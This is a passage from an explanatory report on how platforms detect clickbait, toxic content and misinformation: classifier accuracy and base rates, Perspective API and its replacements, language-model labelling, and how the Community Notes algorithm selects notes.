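| Michaluk and colleagues | 4,000 | F1 0.84 | F1 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues, first dataset | 717 | 89% correct | 94% correct |
| Same study, second dataset | 600 | 86% correct | 88% correct |
| Same study, third dataset | 200 | 66% correct | 74% correct |
| Anđelić and colleagues | about 290 | F1 0.73 | F1 0.78 |

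In Zhang and colleagues' results, accuracy depends more on the dataset than on the method. Their trained detector is 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the instructed model, but its accuracy varies by about 20 points between datasets. A platform therefore can't assume that a published accuracy figure will hold for its own posts.

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong also depends on how common clickbait is. In *ClickGuard*, the same detector that scored 0.91 wrongly flagged 150 of 2,007 honest headlines and missed 208 of 1,993 clickbait ones. About half of the test headlines were clickbait, so only 8% of the flags were wrong. If clickbait made up 5% of a feed of 10,000 headlines, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 448 of the 500 clickbait headlines and wrongly flag about 710 honest ones. About six in ten flags would then be wrong.

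Estimates of how common clickbait is depend partly on who judges the headlines. In the Croatian study, five volunteers judged each of 2,907 headlines without reading the articles, and by majority vote they labelled 53% as clickbait. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent detector errors therefore reflect disagreement about what "clickbait" means.

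The language models in that study kept making two kinds of mistake. They flagged factual headlines that sounded dramatic, such as one that used the word "Sensation" to announce Niko Kovač as Bayern's new coach. They also missed calm headlines that left out the main fact, such as one that said only that "he" hadn't needed an editor because he knew everything about writing. A detector of this kind would very likely flag the bridge report. Flagging it would be correct under Facebook's withholding test, but would demote an article that 80% of readers found worth their time.

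### Comparing the promise with the content

A platform can avoid some of these mistakes by checking the headline or thumbnail against what follows it. Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Separating Clicks from Baits* on 2,843 YouTube videos from eight countries, about half of them with misleading thumbnails. They gave language models each video's thumbnail and subtitles, along with a written description of the video, and asked whether the thumbnail was misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was right 93.8% of the time when its instructions included two similar videos with the correct answers.

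That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only videos on which both raters agreed, which removed the hardest cases. On an older set of 197 videos, the same approach reached an F1 score of 0.72, barely above the 0.715 of a specialised detector from 2021.

Comparing the thumbnail with the video also added little to accuracy. In a test without the two examples, Claude was right 87.8% of the time from the thumbnail alone and 89.2% with the subtitles and description as well, excluding cases where it refused to answer. Most of its success therefore came from recognising what misleading thumbnails tend to look like. Adding subtitles did help it find more misleading thumbnails, raising recall from 80% to 90%.

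The models had particular trouble with thumbnails that advertised a full film when the video was only a slideshow. The laptop video would be even harder to classify because it does eventually reveal a setting, so its subject matches what was advertised. A model would have to assess whether the advice works and whether the video needed to be nine minutes long.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Naveed and colleagues estimate it at about four cents per video, or $25 million a month for all of YouTube's uploads, which is 0.5% of YouTube's revenue. They expect the cost to keep falling.

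### Asking users and raters

Facebook's 2014 announcement also drew on a survey in which people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. This supports demoting clickbait but doesn't show which posts are clickbait. To identify those posts, a platform can pay raters to judge headlines or use an item-level survey, which asks a user about one item, for instance whether it was worth their time. YouTube uses survey ratings to estimate "valued watchtime", the time people spend watching videos they consider valuable.

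In the invented table, the survey classifies all three items correctly, but a platform may struggle to get enough answers. If it surveys one click in a thousand and the bridge report gets 5,000 clicks, the platform will have about five answers. Platforms therefore train models to predict how people would have answered. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform's predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Averaging predictions over many viewers should give a better estimate for a post, unless the model makes the same mistake for all of them.

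Surveys can also miss exaggeration. One of Facebook's examples from 2017 is a headline claiming that ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth. A reader who believes the article may say it was worth their time. Raters who check the claim could catch the exaggeration, but they can judge only a small share of posts and often disagree, as they did in Croatia.

These methods work best at different stages. A headline classifier can act before anyone has clicked on a post, but it makes enough mistakes that its first penalty should be mild. Once people have clicked, the platform can use reading time and survey answers to increase or remove the penalty. The eclipse article and the bridge report would then recover fairly quickly, provided the first penalty left them enough readers to produce this evidence.

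### Spammy captions and AI-generated posts

In 2025, Meta announced measures against a related problem. According to Engadget, it would reduce the reach of creators who posted "long, distracting captions" or captions unrelated to the picture or video, and stop them from earning money from their posts. An unrelated caption, like a misleading thumbnail, doesn't match the content, and a platform can check for this as soon as the post goes up. A long caption is weaker evidence, since a photographer might write 500 words about how they took a picture.

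Engadget noted that the announcement didn't mention "AI slop", low-grade AI-generated material such as the "Shrimp Jesus" images that spread on Facebook. Most of the signals described above don't catch these images. People can see the whole picture in the feed without clicking, so there is no quick return to measure. The images also collect many likes and comments, which the 2014 signals counted in a post's favor. There may be no link for Click-Gap to measure and no headline to classify, and the caption may describe the picture exactly.

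Spammers can use AI to generate a sober headline and an article that matches it, so comparing the two won't reveal that the article is filler. They can also produce hundreds of versions with little effort, so each gets too few clicks or survey answers to judge. Platforms can pool the evidence for each account, as Facebook did for Pages in 2016, but this does little against spammers who keep opening new accounts.

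## Identifying toxic and hostile content

Whether a post is toxic depends partly on how people take it, so detectors try to predict people's reactions. The best-known detector is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for narrower categories, such as insults, threats and profanity.

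### From ratings to a score

People first read a large set of comments and mark the ones that fit the definition. If three of ten raters mark a comment as toxic, its label is 0.3. A model then learns to predict these labels from the text, so it can give a score between 0 and 1 to a comment that nobody has rated.

To act on the score, a platform needs a cut-off. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) used 0.3 in a browser extension that hid toxic posts. The scores came from Detoxify, an open-source model trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. A score of 0.3 is a prediction that three in ten raters would call the post toxic, so the extension could hide a post that seven in ten people found acceptable. Coral, a comment tool for newsrooms, set its default cut-off at 0.8, which would allow a post scoring 0.5 that the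 extension would hide.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that a Perspective score shows how many people would find a comment toxic. They argue that it reflects the model's confidence. Jigsaw scaled the scores on a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in normal conversation.

A large survey supports them. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in 2019 and 2020. They recruited 17,280 Americans and had five of them rate each comment, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

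| Perspective score | Comments that most raters called at least moderately toxic |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 19% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 51% |

If the score were the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, nearly every comment in the bottom row should have qualified. Some of the gap may come from the rating scale, because "slightly toxic" doesn't count here. Still, low scores were reliable, unlike high ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Perspective is better suited to re-ranking or advising moderators than to outright filtering. A platform can find out what its own scores mean by paying people to rate a sample of posts from each score band.

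### What the scores get wrong

Some errors come from the raters. In the survey, the five raters gave identical ratings to only 15% of comments. Kumar and colleagues deliberately picked many borderline comments, so raters would agree more often on an ordinary feed. But even when all five found a comment toxic, they almost never chose the same set of reasons, such as insult or threat.

Other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of abuse, and 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important. Liberals and conservatives had nearly the same odds.

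The model also makes errors, often because it reacts to single words. Kumar and colleagues examined the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective had most overestimated relative to human ratings, and 82 of them contained profanity. One was "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the 100 comments whose toxicity it had most underestimated, 39 attacked women or minorities. Spelling tricks could also lower scores. Joining a swear word to the words around it cut one score from 0.93 to 0.21.

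Words for minorities cause similar errors. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Fairness matters* traces such mistakes to training data in which people had used words like "gay" to harass others. In an older test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that a harmless comment by a gay man scored 30% for toxicity in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

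Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers on Perspective, also report that the tool flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hatred expressed without slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), however, describes earlier tests that found no systematic bias against particular groups, although those tests left out dialect.

Perspective also scores each comment without its context. If a woman writes, "A man on the bus just called me a stupid cow, and nobody said a word," the insult may earn her post a high score, and demoting it would silence the person who was abused. If someone answers a nervous newcomer with "Another brilliant contribution from our resident genius," others in the thread would recognize the sarcasm, but a model that relies on rude words may miss it. Giving the model the rest of the conversation, including who is speaking to whom, would help with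 both posts. It would also mean handling more personal data, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge.

### When most flags are wrong

In tests, Detoxify scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one about 98.6% of the time. But toxic posts are rare in most feeds, which causes the same problem as with clickbait, and more severely.

Take an invented classifier that catches 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and run it on 100,000 posts.

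| Toxic share of posts | Toxic posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% |
| 7% | 6,300 | 4,650 | 10,950 | 58% |

At 1% there are 99 harmless posts for every toxic one, so even a small error rate on the harmless posts produces most of the flags. If r is the toxic share, then:

Share of flags that are right = 0.90r / (0.90r + 0.05(1 − r))

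The share of posts that a classifier flags is also a poor estimate of the share that are toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies it checked. If the invented classifier flagged 7% of a feed, only about 2.4% of the posts would be toxic, and about 30% of the flags would be right. Detoxify's error rates on real feeds may be quite different, but the extension's 7% would still need to be corrected for them.

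A higher cut-off can increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose it lowers the catch rate to 70% and the share of non-toxic posts wrongly flagged to 1%. If 1% of 100,000 posts are toxic, 700 of the 1,690 flags are correct, or 41%, but the classifier misses another 200 toxic posts.

The problem is worse for groups whose dialect is more often wrongly flagged as toxic. If 1% of posts in a dialect were toxic and the original classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only 8% of its flags there would be right. An overall accuracy figure could easily hide this.

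### What replaces Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it after 31 December and won't help customers move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Anyone can keep a copy and run it | Inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity; covers 7 languages, against Perspective's 18 |
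| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free | Fixed list of 13 categories; OpenAI can change the model behind it |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that apply a written policy | Results depend on who writes the policy, and how |

Unannounced changes to a model can make a carefully chosen cut-off unsuitable. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, and when researchers rescored a widely used set of text prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use open models with clear version numbers. They also recommend publishing the instructions given to any language model used as a judge.

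Some communities have already switched to general-purpose language models. One reply on the support forum of Discourse, a forum software company, recommends a feature that uses a language model to screen posts against each community's own rules.

### Turning a survey scale into a prompt

A language model can follow a written definition, so it can also score posts for qualities much broader than rudeness. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) did this for eight anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists measure with surveys. These include partisan animosity (dislike of the other party and its supporters), support for partisan violence, and opposition to working with the other party.

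Surveys measure the attitudes of people, so the researchers had to adapt the scale to posts.

1. **Change the question.** A survey asks how warmly someone feels towards the other party. The researchers asked how far a post would promote dislike of that party in its readers.
2. **Write a scoring rule.** For partisan animosity, they looked for name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither scored 1, a post with one scored 2 and a post with both scored 3.
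3. **Rate posts by hand.** Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts on all eight attitudes and added up the ratings, giving each post a total between 8 and 24.
4. **Turn the rules into prompts.** They gave GPT-4 the same definitions and rules, and asked for a rating and a reason. They refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200.

Under the rule for partisan animosity, "Those crooks are destroying everything we love!" would score 3, and "Their tax plan would cost most families money" would score 1.

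GPT-4's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 out of 1 for partisan animosity and 0.73 for partisan violence. It was −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. Very few posts supported such practices, which makes agreement hard to achieve.

The rule for undemocratic practices is also rather loose. A post that supports no such practice can still get 2 out of 3 for name-calling or emotional language. The total therefore partly measures angry tone, though Jia and colleagues accept that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice. Because the human raters had also written the rules, their agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that the public would accept them, though it is good evidence that a model can apply them.

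The researchers then tested the effects of using the scores. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of six versions of a mock feed, each with 60 political posts, or to no feed. Afterwards participants rated how they felt about the other party on a 100-point scale.

| Feed | Animosity compared with the engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 points |
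| Anti-democratic posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| Chronological order | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Balance of left and right | −1.0 (not significant) |

A second experiment, in June 2023, had 558 new participants. Demotion based on GPT-4's scores reduced animosity by 5.5 points, compared with 5.9 points for demotion based on the researchers' own ratings. People spent about as long on the feeds with demotion as on the engagement-ranked one. The warnings, unlike demotion, made participants more worried about free speech. None of the feeds in the first experiment changed support for undemocratic practices.

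Chronological order reduced hostility as much as demotion did, so a platform could have got the same result without scoring any posts. But platforms have commercial reasons to avoid chronological feeds, and scoring gives them another way to reduce hostility. The mock feed also exposed participants to much more politics than most real feeds, where political posts make up only a few per cent of the content. It contained only political posts, and participants answered questions straight after reading it. Later field experiments tested similar scores on people's own feeds.

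### Scoring constructive posts

In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental scores for "bridging attributes", qualities that it hoped would help people talk across divides. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) list the definitions in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*.

| Attribute | A comment scores highly if it... |
|---|---|
| Affinity | points to interests or outlooks the writer shares with others |
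| Compassion | shows concern or support for other people's feelings |
| Curiosity | asks questions to understand someone better |
| Nuance | includes several points of view or useful context |
| Personal story | backs up a point with the writer's own experience |
| Reasoning | makes specific, well-argued points without provocation |
| Respect | shows appreciation or accepts that someone has a point |

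Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used these scores to re-rank real feeds. One ranking used the average of the bridging attributes. Another subtracted the average of negative attributes, such as insult and moral outrage, from that average, so a post averaging 0.6 on the bridging attributes and 0.2 on the negative ones would get 0.4.

The attributes describe how a post is written, which only partly indicates whether it brings people together. A compassionate, well-argued post may still appeal to only one party. Bridging-based ranking addresses this more directly by ranking posts on approval from people who usually disagree. As with predicted engagements, a high score for personal story can also offset a low score for reasoning.

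Some of the attributes overlap heavily. Kyrychenko and colleagues applied the scores to people's conversations with chatbots and found that reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that they had to combine the two scores. People gave higher ratings to chatbot replies with more of this combined quality and lower ratings to those that told personal stories. This is weak evidence about feeds, because a personal story from a friend differs from one told by a chatbot.

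The bridging scores will disappear along with Perspective. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, has published a set of comments that people labelled for bridging qualities, which could help someone build a replacement.

### Accuracy and political bias in language-model labels

*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites studies in which GPT-4's ratings tracked the human average more closely than the median rater's did. But a language model that does well on one task can make large errors in a consistent direction on another.

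*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compares language models' labels with human labels on standard collections of tweets. Human labellers classed 67.5% of the tweets about abortion as "against". Mistral and Qwen each classed 43.9% that way, and Zephyr only 27.9%, because they labelled many strong opinions as neutral. Different instructions helped, but the best result was 53.9%. Mistral over-flagged hate speech, marking 75.2% of tweets as hateful when the human figure was 43.0%. A platform that used Mistral's hate-speech labels to demote posts would demote many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but a company that has to score every post has good reason to use a small, cheap one.

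Political bias is another concern. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites studies that found a mild to strong left-wing lean in most leading models, especially on polarised topics. Some models also rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones.

This doesn't prove that a model's toxicity labels favour the left, but instructions can bias them. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports tests of models told to adopt a left-wing or right-wing persona. With a left-wing persona, the small model Llama-3.1-8B flagged more hate speech against both sides. Two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their persona's side.

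A platform can check its toxicity classifier for partisan bias by swapping the party names in insults and comparing the scores. It should also have raters from both parties review a sample of posts the classifier has flagged, because the two sides don't always use the same insults.

### Whose idea of toxic?

Critics object that a toxicity score presents the raters' norms as a fact about the post. The survey largely supports this objection, since people's identities and experiences affected what they called toxic. Two common replies are to choose raters by group or to let each user set their own cut-off.

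Perspective API's researchers tried the group approach by comparing models trained on labels from different groups of raters. They found that a rater's identity affected how they labeled comments about identity. A platform could use this approach to give more weight to gay raters' labels on comments about gay people, for example. But people within a group also disagree. Kumar and colleagues found that setting a separate cut-off for each demographic group raised accuracy at predicting which comments people wanted to see by at most 21%, while setting one for each person raised it by 86%, from 0.37 to 0.68.

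The 86% probably overstates the benefit. The researchers appear to have chosen and tested each person's cut-off on the same 20 comments. For 22% of participants the best cut-off was zero, which flags everything, and participants who wanted nothing removed got a cut-off of 1. For both groups, the cut-off records how much filtering they want, and the toxicity score adds nothing. Someone who hates slurs but doesn't mind swearing would also need a separate cut-off for each category, and raters agree even less about categories than about toxicity overall.

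Personal cut-offs also do little for the people under attack, because a reader who chooses to see everything can still read and share insults about a neighbour. Many participants also saw the issue as more than personal taste. In 70% of the cases where they didn't want a comment in their own feed, they thought no platform should allow it.

Personal settings therefore work best for things like profanity, where the main question is what the reader can tolerate. For abuse aimed at other people, a platform needs a common standard and has to decide whose judgement counts. Hartmann and colleagues want developers to define toxicity together with the communities it affects, and to record disagreement between groups instead of just averaging the ratings. A comment with an average score of 0.3 might mildly bother people in every group, or it might be one that almost all gay raters called toxic and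 almost nobody else did. A platform may want to treat those two comments differently, but it can't distinguish them by their average score.

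## Identifying misinformation

A model can often recognise an insult from its wording, but wording rarely reveals whether a claim is true. For example, the post "The council voted last night to close the Elm Street clinic" would read the same if the council had voted to keep the clinic open, so somebody has to check the council's records. A false claim may also become true within days of being posted.

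A classifier given only the text has to rely on clues such as excited language or phrases from earlier hoaxes. It would miss the calm clinic post and flag true reports that sound dramatic. If false posts are rare, it would also have the same base-rate problem as a toxicity classifier. A language model that can search the web is more likely to judge a post correctly, but there may be no reliable source yet on an event from the night before.

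### True posts that mislead

A post can also mislead people without containing a false sentence. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied this in COVID vaccine content on Facebook. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, they used thousands of survey results and AI to estimate how more than 13,000 posts affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. They then multiplied each link's estimated effect by the number of people who had seen it, and compared links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged vaccine-sceptical links.

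Seeing a flagged link reduced people's intention to vaccinate more than seeing an unflagged one, but far more people saw the unflagged links. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP reported that unflagged content lowered the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and flagged content by 0.05 points, a 46-fold difference. One of the unflagged items was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died after a COVID vaccination. The death was real, but the article could easily lead readers to overestimate the danger.

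These are estimates of what people intended to do, and the researchers didn't observe who got vaccinated. The figure of 46 also depends on fact-checking, because Facebook demoted flagged posts, which may have limited the damage they did. A platform that acts only on false claims will still miss most of this kind of harm, but demoting every true story that discourages vaccination would suppress legitimate news.

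Platforms have four main ways to find misinformation without relying on tone.

| Method | Coverage | Speed | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' verdicts, spread to copies | Few claims, but many copies of each | Slow for the first post, fast for copies | Missing altered copies; catching posts that reuse an image to correct it |
| Penalties for repeat offenders | Everything the offender posts | Starts only after several verdicts | Demoting the offender's true posts |
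| Ratings of sources | Every link to a rated site | Immediate | Missing misleading stories from good sources |
| Notes by users | Almost any public post, but few get a note | Hours to days | Leaving disputed claims without a note |

### Fact-checks and their copies

Meta pays outside organisations to fact-check posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, though no longer in the United States. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes the arrangement in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026). Fact-checkers prioritise claims that are timely, trending and consequential. When they rate a post false, altered or partly false, Meta may demote it, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement. The programme exempts opinions and politicians' own statements.

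A person needs time to check a post, but software can then look for copies of it. In 2020, Meta's US partners completed about 300 fact-checks in one month, and the company labelled about 180 million items over the year. If that month was typical, each fact-check led to an average of about 50,000 labels. The true ratio may be lower, because some labels may have come from fact-checks in other countries.

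Matching is easy when someone reposts the same file, but when people crop an image or reword a claim, the software needs a threshold for how similar two posts must be. For example, thousands of people might share a 2011 photo of a flooded hospital as if it showed their own city today. A threshold loose enough to catch the cropped versions would also catch a post that says, "This photo is from 2011. Our hospital is fine." If Meta demoted everything with that image, it would demote the correction too. For the user-written notes that have replaced US fact-checks, Meta now asks people whether a note also belongs on a nearly identical post before adding it.

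Matching also can't help with a claim that nobody has checked. Three hundred fact-checks a month is ten a day for the whole country, so the clinic post would probably never get one.

### Penalising and rating sources

A platform can apply each fact-checking verdict to the account or website that posted the claim, not only to the claim itself. Under Meta's fact-checking programme, a source that repeatedly posts false content collects strikes. After enough strikes, Meta reduces the reach of everything the source posts, and the source can lose advertising income.

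Suppose a hoax site publishes 100 posts a month, 60 of them false, and fact-checkers find three of the false ones. Penalizing the whole site demotes the 57 false posts they missed, but also 40 true ones, which may be acceptable. Now suppose fact-checkers also find three false articles at a newspaper that publishes 5,000 a month. If the platform counts only the false posts found, it penalizes the newspaper as heavily as the hoax site and demotes thousands of sound articles. Dividing that count by the source's total output would be fairer but still rough, because fact-checkers don't choose posts at random and may look harder at sources they already distrust.

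Strikes take effect only after misinformation has done damage, but ratings of sources, like Facebook's Click-Gap scores, apply as soon as someone posts a link. Experts can rate a news outlet on whether it corrects its mistakes, for example, or separates news from opinion. Li and Gao used ratings of this general kind for "low-credibility" sites in their study of X.

Some users distrust experts, so a platform might ask the public to identify misinformation instead. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reviews several studies of this approach. In one, people on both sides of politics largely agreed about which news sources were good, and in another they still agreed after learning that their ratings might affect what appeared in feeds. Small, politically balanced groups could also predict whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. Balance matters because a group drawn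 mainly from one party might mark down the other party's outlets.

The evidence on crowds is mixed. One study in the review found that even well-informed participants with help from algorithms did worse than professional fact-checkers, while another found that a large enough informed panel could do better than three expert journalists. People also have little information for judging outlets that are new or local.

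Both kinds of rating apply to a whole outlet, so they would do nothing about the *Tribune* article, which came from an established newspaper. Like Click-Gap, they also miss posts without links, including most rumours that people type out themselves. Researchers have nonetheless tested how removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds affects their beliefs.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

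Twitter, now X, launched a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm selects which notes everyone sees.

An early version showed a note if 84% of its ratings were favourable. A large group from one political side could meet that standard without convincing anyone else. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, therefore built a model that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It is a form of bridging-based ranking. For each rater u and note n, the model predicts a rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

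Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who call most notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note once the model has allowed for everything else.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater factor and the note factor. They place each rater and each note on a single line of disagreement. When both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and when the signs differ it lowers it.

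In an example with two invented notes, the first two terms are zero to keep the arithmetic simple. One rater has a factor of +1 and the other a factor of −1.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Rater at +1 | Rater at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 |
| Note 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00 | 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80 |

The algorithm publishes a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, so it publishes Note 1 but not Note 2. An average across raters could easily favor Note 2 instead. If four in five raters were at +1, the average prediction would be 0.64 for Note 2 and 0.48 for Note 1.

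The model estimates these values by fitting all the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts (0.15) as on the factors (0.03). So when one side likes a note and the other doesn't, a large note factor fits the ratings with the smallest penalty. When both sides like it, the factor can't account for the ratings, so the note intercept has to rise.

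The threshold of 0.40 dates from the original system, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still reports it for the main version of the model. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and a note between the two thresholds needs more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes a second condition, that the note factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5, which Note 2 also fails.

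The system also filters the raters. In the 2022 version, the algorithm ran once to produce provisional results. It then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those results less than 66% of the time, and those whose own notes had done badly, and ran again. This step removed about half of the raters and ratings.

The model finds whatever division among raters best explains their past ratings, without being told who is on the left or right. In the American data, one dimension captured this division, and adding a second barely improved the predictions. An expert consulted by the Oversight Board pointed out that in another country the main division among raters might be over memes or a football star. The model would then favour notes supported by both sides, even if that division has little to do with the country's real conflicts. The Board also worries that two large groups who disagree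 about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, so that a false note about that minority gets support from both.

### Are the chosen notes accurate?

A high note intercept is evidence of broad agreement, which isn't the same as truth. For COVID vaccines, at least, notes with broad agreement were also usually accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate. They run Community Notes at X, but they didn't carry out that study.

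Notes also seem to change what people believe. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a note. Notes chosen by the algorithm made people about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by this type of algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans in particular found the algorithm's notes more helpful, by about ten percentage points.

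### Most notes never appear

The requirement for agreement keeps out many bad notes but also good ones. The Oversight Board cites a study of X in which only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another study found that for 74% of the misleading posts with an accurate proposed note, nobody outside the programme saw the note.

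Disagreement is only part of the reason, because many notes don't attract enough raters. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer than the ten ratings that publication requires in practice. Other notes have plenty of ratings, most of them favourable, but the favourable ratings come mainly from one side.

Estimates of how fast notes appear depend on what they measure. One study found an average gap of 65.7 hours between a post and its published note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found a median of about six hours between the writing of a note and its first verdict. A few very late notes can raise an average but not a median, and the six-hour figure excludes the time before a note was written and the notes that never got a verdict.

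Even six hours can be too long in a crisis. At the height of the 2024 riots that followed the Southport stabbings in England, five prominent accounts that spread false claims published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

Organised voting can also remove a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note correcting the post reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and within about a day the note had lost that status. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, since ordinary ratings can also change a note's status. But the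 Oversight Board cites research in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

### Meta's switch from fact-checks to notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes, built on X's open-source algorithm. The US programme closed that April. According to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, promised that the notes would come "with no penalties attached".

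In the United States, Meta has replaced fact-checks, which it used to demote posts, with notes, which label a post without lowering its position. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, as updated in September 2026, a note doesn't affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it, and the author gets no strike. Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that X doesn't automatically reduce the reach of a post with a note either.

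Comparisons between community notes and fact-checking depend heavily on what people count. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026), which argues in support of fact-checkers, contrasts 900 notes published in the first six months with about 35 million posts that carried fact-check labels in the European Union over a similar period. But many of those posts were presumably labelled because they matched content that had already been checked, so the figures don't show how many claims people checked under each system.

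By September 2026, the programme had also grown to more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes by Meta's count, according to Mündges's *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). Meta now claims twice the daily volume of its former US fact-checking, and a spokesperson put the current figure at about 240 notes a day. Meta is probably comparing notes with original fact-checks, not with labelled posts. It was labelling almost half a million items a day in 2020, so the claim can hold for labelled posts only if each note appears on thousands of copies or if labelling had fallen sharply by 2025.

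Community Notes also often cover different posts from those that professionals fact-check. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and election fraud. AFP is a single fact-checker, and Meta's system is newer than X's, but the low shares show that volunteers aren't doing the same job as the professionals they replaced.

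*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examines 6,519 notes published over one month, before the November 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to correct, but many others gave opinions or unnecessary context. A platform that used notes to demote posts would therefore also need to separate notes that identify false claims from notes that add background. Otherwise it would demote accurate posts because someone had added useful context.

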